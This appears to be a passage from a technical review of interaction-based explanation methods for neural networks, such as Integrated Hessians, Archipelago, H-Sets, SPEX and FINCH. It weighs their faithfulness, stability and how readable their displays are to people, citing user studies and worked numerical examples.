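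The baseline can reverse the sign of an interaction. For f = x1 × x2 at (1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives a pair score of 0.25 from the baseline (0, 0), zero from (1, 0) and −0.25 from (2, 0). All three are correct by the formula. Moving from (2, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the first feature and raises the second, and lowering one factor reduces the benefit of raising the other. A reader who doesn't know the baseline cannot tell this from the score. Janizek and colleagues often average over several baselines from the training data, which avoids relying on one arbitrary choice but makes the comparison harder to picture.

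Smoothing mostly changes the size of the pair score. In the max example, the pair score changed nearly 80-fold, reaching −22 at the lowest noise level, while the SmoothGrad scores changed much less, from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.76, 0.24). Readers have no natural scale for judging whether −22 is strong or weak.

Different interaction indices also give the same pair of features different scores. For f = x1 × x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) where needed, the Hessian gives the pair a score of 1, while Integrated Hessians gives it two entries of 0.25. The Shapley interaction index also gives 1; for two features, it is their joint effect minus their separate effects. The Hessian and the Shapley index agree here, but they can differ completely when a network is flat at the input and curved elsewhere, like the network trained on exclusive or.

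Finally, the pair score depends on which output the software explains. If a two-class network's logit is a plain sum of two features, the features don't interact in the logit but do interact in the probability, because the function that converts a logit into a probability is curved. When both features raise the logit, their pair score in the Hessian of the probability is positive below a probability of 0.5, negative above it and zero at 0.5. The reader could therefore see an interaction that comes only from the conversion.

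### Adding the pairs up again

To make a readable picture, a designer can add up each feature's row of scores to get one number per feature. With Integrated Hessians, these sums equal the Integrated Gradients scores, so the picture shows nothing that required the extra computation. For example, Drug 1's main effect of 0.25 and its pair score of −0.75 add up to −0.5, the first-order score in the table. Butler and colleagues stress that nobody can detect an interaction from first-order attributions alone.

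Adding up a row of the smoothed Hessian gives how fast a feature's slope would change if every feature rose equally. In the max example, this sum is zero for both features, since raising both equally doesn't change which is larger. The resulting map would be blank, although the two features interact strongly.

Summing absolute values would avoid the cancellation. The resulting map would show how much each feature interacts with others, but not which others or in which direction.

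### How well people read interactions

The most direct evidence comes from Jin and colleagues' interviews with 32 adults in the Vancouver area without technical training in AI or data science. In sessions of about 67 minutes, participants imagined using AI for tasks such as pricing a house, checking their risk of diabetes or studying birds for an exam. A researcher walked them through printed cards showing 12 forms of explanation, answered their questions, and then asked them to choose and rank the cards that would help.

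All participants intuitively understood feature attribution, which the cards showed as a bar chart or a coloured image. They selected it in 143 of 248 cases. Only a few could correctly interpret the heat map of two interacting features. One participant called it "less accessible to understand", although the researcher had explained the cards and checked for remaining questions.

This evidence is only suggestive. Jin and colleagues recruited a convenience sample, did not set a scored reading test and report no exact count for the heat map. The cards contained placeholder values rather than a real model's output. The heat map showed predictions rather than pair scores, and predictions are arguably easier to understand. People who struggled with the heat map would probably struggle with a table of pair scores too, but no participant saw one.

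People seem to struggle with the display more than with the idea. Looking at a plot of house size against price, one participant objected that a smaller house built ten years ago could sell for more than a larger one from 1980, which correctly explains why size alone can't determine the price. Another asked to pick two features and see how they were related, but spoke of a "correlation" between age and blood sugar. Correlated features need not interact in the model, so even a clear display of interactions might not show what the reader wants to know.

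In a stricter test of the limits of reading interactions, psychologists Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. In a two-way interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. In a three-way interaction, that dependence itself changes with a third variable, and so on. The participants were 30 academics, who had to complete unfinished descriptions of sets of bar graphs (University of Queensland, 2005).

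Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process. Halford also warned that when a task exceeds this limit, people may simplify it and make the wrong decision.

A single pair score is well within the limit, since it involves two features. A long list of pairs may not exceed it either, because a second-order attribution is a sum, and a patient reader can go through it one term at a time. Halford and colleagues chose problems that people can't easily break into smaller parts. Their result applies more directly to third- and higher-order attributions, or to a reader who has to consider several overlapping pairs at once to understand one prediction. The participants were academics, and the general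 public may do worse.

The choice of graph may also matter. Matthews, Broderick and Kozlowski (2026), in *Learning to detect patterns in 2 × 2 graphs*, trained 416 adults to sort simple graphs of two factors, each with two levels. The target pattern was either an interaction or an overall difference due to one of the factors. Participants weren't told what to look for, but pressed one of two keys for each of 192 graphs and learned from the feedback. Half the conditions used bar graphs, and half used line graphs of the same numbers.

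Most people assigned to look for interactions were almost perfectly accurate with line graphs but did much worse with bar graphs. In a line graph, an interaction appears as two lines with different slopes, a visual shortcut that a table of scores lacks. People looking for the overall effect of the factor on the horizontal axis stayed near chance in both formats, so an interaction is not always the hardest pattern to see. People who trained on bar graphs also often reported an overall effect of a factor only when an interaction was present, a confusion similar to the one that main effects can cause.

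This qualifies the limit that Halford and colleagues found, since they used bar graphs. But the format may have mattered less to the academics they tested. Matthews and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts, unlike novices, described equivalent line and bar graphs in much the same way. The task that Matthews and colleagues set also required people only to recognise a pattern in an unlabelled graph, not to understand what it meant for a model's prediction.

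### How complexity slows readers down

Another line of research measures which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules matched foods to an alien's preferences, or medicines to its symptoms, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict the recommendation, check a given one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

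Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, three in each of two subject areas. They varied the size of the explanation, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same condition appeared. They measured response time, accuracy and how easy people found the explanation to use. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, consistently across tasks and subject areas.

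An earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that almost every added complexity lengthened response times, and that extra lines and new concepts did so much more than repetition. Jin and colleagues report that it sampled 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

These results suggest that pair scores will be much harder to read if readers treat "not bad" as a new concept built from two words, but only slightly harder if they see it as two familiar words mentioned again. The effect of extra lines carries over more easily, because a five-word sentence has ten pairs, so a list of its pairs is twice as long as a list of its words.

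The comparison has other limits. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and a careful participant could always work out the right answer from them. Attribution scores are approximate and only partly determine the output, so a reader may not be able to predict it correctly however long they study the scores. Longer response times also don't prove worse understanding, and a harder explanation can be worth the extra time if it is the one that gives the right answer.

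### No direct trial with people

The claim that second-order attributions are harder to read rests on indirect evidence. We found no trial from 2026 or earlier that gave one group first-order explanations and another group second-order explanations of the same model, then asked both to predict its outputs. This gap is not unusual, since Rong and colleagues cite a review in which only about 20% of projects that evaluated explanations involved human subjects. They also found that user studies of explanations rarely draw on research about cognition.

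The closest comparison uses automated measures instead of people. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested explanations of two small transformers, BERT and BART. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, or check a claim against evidence. The study compared scores for single tokens (words or pieces of words), pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans (longer stretches of text). Each pair joined part of one text to part of the other, such as a word in the claim and a word in the evidence.

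Their measure of complexity is entropy:

−Σ p_i ln(p_i)

where p_i is item i's share of the total absolute score. If ten items have equal scores, the entropy is 2.30. If one item has 91% of the total and the other nine have 1% each, it is 0.50, and the explanation has a clear main point. Token pairs consistently had higher entropy than single tokens or span pairs, which scored about the same as each other. Token pairs often did worse than a random baseline.

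Sun and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate the model's predictions, with and without the explanations. Span pairs helped it most in 9 of 12 comparisons, improving its F1 score, which balances precision and recall, by up to 7.9 points. So, at least for a network, explanations with interactions can be more useful than single scores. Their form also matters, since "the actor" paired with "a man on stage" carries more meaning than "actor" paired with "stage".

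It is uncertain how much of this applies to human readers. The entropy measure compares lists of equal length, so it does not account for the much larger number of pairs. It also does not account for the ambiguity of signs or the effort of looking at two places at once. Sun and colleagues flattened the pairs to equalise the number of tokens, and suggest testing visual displays with people in later work. None of their methods used the input Hessian to score pairs, although one was based on Integrated Gradients.

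Sun and colleagues defend using the imitating network as a stand-in for people by citing earlier work in which such scores correlated with human judgements. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports a problem with a newer version of this approach, in which a large language model replaces the human reader. The model can make predictions without using the explanations, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped. Sun and colleagues partly guard against this by subtracting the score of a network that saw no explanations, but a network can also benefit from patterns in the explanations that a person would never notice.

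### When the easy map is wrong

An explanation that is easy to read helps only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. In the two-drug model, the Integrated Gradients scores for a patient who takes both drugs are −0.5 and −1.5. A bar chart of these scores is easy to read, but it suggests stopping both drugs, which would raise the predicted improvement from −2 to 0. Stopping only drug 2 would be better, because it would raise the predicted improvement to 1.

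The second-order scores take longer to read but lead to the better choice. Drug 1 has a positive main effect, and the harm comes from drug 2 and the pair. The scores still need careful reading, because removing every term that involves drug 2 leaves 0.25, while the actual result without drug 2 is 1. An index that starts from each drug's effect alone would give 1 for drug 1, 0 for drug 2 and −3 for the pair, and would predict that result exactly.

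A simple bar chart can make features look independent, and some of Jin and colleagues' participants read one that way, usually when they were looking for ways to improve a predicted outcome. One planned to focus on blood sugar and pay less attention to calories because the bar for calories was shorter. But eating less may itself affect blood sugar, and the model may combine the two features. Participants may have asked fewer questions because the chart was easy to understand.

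Janizek and colleagues trained a network to predict how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, using 12,362 measurements and 1,235 input features. By the first-order scores, the most important feature was whether the pair included the drug Venetoclax. Its contribution was generally positive but varied widely between samples, and the first-order scores could not show why.

The second-order scores attributed part of the variation to the other drug. Venetoclax had a strong negative interaction with Artemisinin, and separate experimental data confirmed that the two work less well together than their individual effects suggest. The interaction tended to be more negative in patients whose cancer cells had higher activity in a particular group of genes. Someone choosing a drug to combine with Venetoclax would need this information, which a ranking of single features would not provide.

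Janizek and colleagues could show the result in an ordinary scatter plot, with one dot per sample. The plot is easy to read because they had already picked one pair of features from the roughly 762,000 possible pairs among 1,235 features.

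## Reducing interactions to something a person can read

Several methods automatically reduce the interactions to a readable number, either by merging features into groups or by keeping only the strongest interactions. Another method lets the user choose. All of them discard information. When explanations are unstable, the most important information to keep is whatever shows the reader that a nearly identical input would get a different explanation.

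### One score for each group

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced Archipelago, which divides the features into groups that don't overlap and gives each group one score. It needs an input and a baseline, such as a sentence and a row of blanks. For each pair of features, it combines four outputs:

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

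Archipelago tests whether two features interact by measuring how much the effect of turning one on changes when the other is also on. A feature that is "on" keeps its input value, and one that is "off" takes its baseline value. The difference is zero if the two effects add up. It is a finite-step version of an entry in the input Hessian, so it also works on ReLU networks. Archipelago squares this difference and averages the squares over two settings, one with all other features on and one with them all off.

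It then keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that share a feature. If "not" interacts with "very" and "very" interacts with "bad", the three words form one group. The group's score is the change in output when only that group is on. The reader sees a sentence with a few coloured groups of words, or an image with a few outlined regions.

This score measures the total effect of two words, so it has the sign a reader would expect. It is negative for "bad" and "awful", whereas a pair score can be positive for two negative adjectives.

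Tsang and colleagues compared the scores with human labels, using film-review phrases that people had rated for sentiment and image segments labelled by object. The phrase results below are correlations. The segment results give the chance that a segment showing the predicted class outscores one that doesn't, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Method | Phrases | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.836 | 0.919 |
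| Integrated Gradients | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Shapley-Taylor interaction index | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 | – |

These figures cover only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores, though the paper reports similar results for other ranges. The comparison puts the last two methods at a disadvantage, because they measure how far the features' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and there is no reason to expect that to match a phrase's sentiment. The labels show how people read a phrase, which may differ from what the network computed. Since the phrases and segments came from the labelled data, the test doesn't show whether Archipelago finds the right groups by itself.

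A group score doesn't show how the features work together. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the functions x1 + x2 − x1x2 and x1x2 both produce the group {x1, x2} with a score of 1. Resetting either feature to its baseline leaves the first function's output at 1 but reduces the second's to 0. Archipelago's pair test gives the two functions opposite signs, but squaring the result removes that difference.

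Grouping can also create instability. Take the function

f = x1x2 + 0.5 x2x3 + 0.5 x4x5

and suppose the software keeps the two strongest pairs. At P = (1, 1, 1.01, 1, 1), these are (x1, x2) and (x2, x3), which merge into {x1, x2, x3} with a score of 1.505. At Q = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1.01), the pair (x4, x5) narrowly beats (x2, x3), so the groups are {x1, x2} with a score of 1 and {x4, x5} with 0.505. The output is 2.005 at both points, the gradient hardly changes and the Hessian doesn't change at all. The reader still sees two quite different explanations.

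Images need an extra step because testing every pair of pixels would take too long. Archipelago first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, so it can only group whole patches.

### Groups of pixels from the Hessian

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, work with individual pixels and use the Hessian to decide which ones belong together:

1. A separate network, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), divides the image into regions.
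2. In a region, H-Sets picks the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score.
3. It computes that pixel's row of the Hessian, using a smooth replacement for the ReLU, and adds every feature whose entry exceeds 0.5.
4. It repeats this from the added features until the set reaches a limit, 2,000 features for ImageNet.
5. It starts again in another region until it has five sets.

H-Sets never needs the full Hessian, but it still takes 16 to 46 seconds for an ImageNet picture, depending on the network.

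H-Sets doesn't use the Hessian to compute the scores. For random subsets of each set, it averages the size of the output's slope in the direction of the subset's features, along the line from a baseline to the input, and adds up the results. The viewer gets one heat map with a few compact regions. The map doesn't show which pixels interact with each other, and because the scores can't be negative, it also doesn't show whether a region supported or opposed the prediction. Each score measures the set's overall influence, rather than the interaction effect Mehrotra and colleagues describe, because the formula doesn't subtract the effects of individual pixels.

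As written, the detection rule also excludes negative interactions, however strong, because it keeps only entries above 0.5. In the max example, the entry for x1 and x2 is negative, so H-Sets would treat the two features as unrelated.

The tests used ImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The faithfulness measure, ROAD, removes the highest-scoring pixels step by step, fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels and records how much the prediction worsens. Higher ROAD scores are better. The last two columns show variants of H-Sets, each with one part changed.

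| Images and network | Integrated Gradients | H-Sets | H-Sets without regions | H-Sets with random starting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
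| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

H-Sets outperformed every other method in the main comparison, including Archipelago and CASO, whose maps are clean largely because of a sparsity penalty. But the supplement adds DeepLIFT, a first-order method, which scored higher than H-Sets on ImageNet with both VGG16 and DenseNet121 (0.43 each).

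The starting pixels matter more than the regions. Choosing them at random lowered faithfulness by 0.09 on average, while removing the regions lowered it by 0.03. On the bird photographs, H-Sets with random starting pixels did worse than plain Integrated Gradients on three of the four networks. So much of H-Sets' faithfulness seems to come from the first-order map that supplies the starting pixels. Varying the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 made little difference, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness, but it could also mean that the Hessian contributes little. A useful control would replace the Hessian step with the 2,000 highest Integrated Gradients scores in each region, but the paper's ablations don't include it.

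### What makes the map look clean

H-Sets also had the sparsest maps in most of the comparisons, with a Gini index between 0.89 and 0.98. Most of this follows from the limit on set size. If every selected feature had the same score and the rest had zero, the index would equal 1 minus the share of features selected. For a 224 × 224 colour image and five full sets, this nearly reproduces the reported values for MobileNetV3 on ImageNet:

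| Limit per set | Share selected | Expected Gini index | Reported Gini index | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.8% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 6.6% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 10.0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 16.6% | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The sparsity score therefore mostly reflects a setting the user chose, so it is weak evidence about the network or about whether a person can read the map.

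It is harder to tell how much of the readability comes from SAM. A viewer may recognise a bird's head because SAM outlined it, whether or not the classifier treats the head as a unit. Mehrotra and colleagues write that SAM keeps merges mostly within one region, but their printed algorithm uses the regions only to choose starting pixels. The shapes on the map come from the classifier's Hessian if SAM only places the starting pixels, but they come partly from SAM if it also restricts the merging.

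Removing the regions made the bird maps sparser, with a Gini index of 0.94 to 0.96 instead of 0.89 to 0.93, but sparse pixels can be scattered and hard to recognise. Only a test with people could show whether the sparser maps are easier to read, and the paper doesn't report one.

The H-Sets paper tests whether SAM hides a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. The researchers trained a digit classifier on images with a small patch that revealed the correct digit, and H-Sets highlighted the patch. This is reassuring, but the patch has clear edges, so it is easy for SAM to segment. A shortcut spread across the image, such as a faint texture, would be a harder test.

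### Keeping the strongest interactions

A long text has too many possible interactions to test one by one. A 512-word review has 130,816 pairs of words and far more groups of at least three words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles up to about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

SPEX masks different combinations of words, sentences or image patches and records the model's output each time. It then approximates the output by a sum of terms, each belonging to one set of features:

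f(m) ≈ Σ_k (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

Here m records which features are present, k is a set of features, and F(k) is the set's strength. A term keeps its size but flips its sign whenever a feature in its set is masked or restored. SPEX finds the large terms using ideas from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a noisy signal. It chooses the masks so that the outputs encode which sets have large terms, and then decodes the outputs.

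The main measure of accuracy is R², computed on random masks, where 1 means that the terms predict the output perfectly. For long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score features one at a time. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered a question using 128 sentences from Wikipedia. The strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

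SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when several features interact strongly, smaller groups of them usually do too, such as pairs of words within a group of three. Boosted decision trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX fits the trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interaction terms from the trees.

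| Task | Features per input | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 256–512 words | DistilBERT |
| Questions about several Wikipedia articles | 64–128 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 256–512 words | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Matching images to captions | 60–85 patches and words | CLIP |

ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear model with one weight per feature. On the two tasks where the researchers checked, about 200 terms were enough to match the full set of terms from the trees.

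A list of 200 terms is still long. The figures in both papers show only a handful, and the reported accuracy doesn't apply to so few. Random masks remove about half the words, so R² measures how well the terms predict the output for text full of gaps, and doesn't show whether they would predict the effect of replacing one word with a synonym. Both papers acknowledge that people find interactions slow or difficult to work through.

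The same approach works for training examples. In a test on CIFAR-10, ProxySPEX found near-duplicate training images whose combined influence on a prediction was less than the sum of their separate influences. It also found images from different classes that helped more together than separately.

### Adding features one at a time

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) lets the user choose which interaction to look at. It works on tables of data, and its running example is a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. The user first picks the hour of the day and sees a curve of the average prediction for each hour, with peaks at rush hour. If the case being explained falls on a weekend, adding the weekday redraws the curve from weekend records only, and an afternoon peak replaces the rush-hour peaks. If the case also falls in winter, adding the season narrows the records to winter weekends.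 Each step shows the new curve beside the previous one and highlights the difference.

FINCH uses only real records, which avoids impossible combinations such as July in winter. It takes at least the 50 records most similar to the case or 5% of the data, whichever is more. But its curves mix the model's behaviour with correlations in the data, so a feature the model ignores can still get a sloping curve if it is correlated with one the model uses. The user also never sees interactions with features they don't think to add, although FINCH ranks the candidates by how strongly they interact.

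Five machine-learning experts evaluated the tool, including one who had helped define its requirements. After a guided introduction, they used it on data about diabetes risk while thinking aloud. They gave it 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, and all understood the idea of narrowing the records.

The five participants had more trouble with an optional view that separates a new feature's main effect from its interaction with the earlier ones. All of them struggled with it, and only three eventually felt they understood it. One participant also misread the "uncertainty" band as the model's uncertainty about its prediction, when it shows how much predictions vary around the average curve.

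The study had five participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that FINCH improves understanding. Still, if experts struggle to separate main effects from interactions after a tutorial, most other users probably will too. The participants also frequently changed the feature values to see directly how the prediction responded to nearby inputs.

### Whether the reader still gets a warning

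None of the main experiments in these five papers slightly changes an input and compares the explanations before and after. The "good stability" that Tsang and colleagues report means that the list of interacting pairs soon stops changing as they check more settings of the other features. Mehrotra and colleagues repeated their measurements five times, which shows the variation between runs on the same images.

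As a rough guide, the table shows what each method would produce for the max example at A = (1.01, 1.00) and B = (1.00, 1.01), with a baseline of (0, 0) where the method needs one. For SPEX, masking a feature sets it to zero, and its numbers are the sizes of the terms.

| Method | At A | At B |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | {x1, x2}: 1.01 | {x1, x2}: 1.01 |
| H-Sets | x1 alone | x2 alone |
| SPEX, all terms | x1: 0.255, x2: 0.250, pair: 0.250 | x1: 0.250, x2: 0.255, pair: 0.250 |
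| SPEX, strongest term only | x1 | x2 |
| FINCH, curve for x1 with x2 added | Flat up to 1.00, then rising | Flat up to 1.01, then rising |

H-Sets has the same instability as the gradient, because Integrated Gradients picks a different starting feature at each point and the detection rule ignores the negative interaction. Archipelago gives the same correct answer at both points, but doesn't show that the gradient jumps between them or that either feature alone would keep the output near 1. With all its terms, SPEX is almost as steady and shows that the features overlap, but if the software displays only the strongest term, the explanation again flips between the two points.

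FINCH is the most useful here if the data contain enough records near the case. Its curve shows that lowering x1 can't bring the output below 1.00, so a reader would see that x1 alone can't change the decision when the threshold is 0.95. FINCH shows this only for the features the user has chosen.

No method in the table explicitly indicates when a nearby input would get a different explanation. The Hessian contains that information, but H-Sets discards it after forming the sets, and Archipelago likewise discards its own measure of interaction strength. Showing the strength beside each group would give readers some warning, but it wouldn't reveal a regrouping like the one between P and Q, where the strengths barely changed.

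Repeating the explanation on slightly altered inputs and marking the groups that still appear would give readers a more direct warning, but it takes more computation. H-Sets would need about three to eight minutes for ten altered copies of an ImageNet picture. For a 256-word review, ProxySPEX's smallest tested setting uses 4,096 masked versions, so ten altered copies would need about 41,000 runs of the model.
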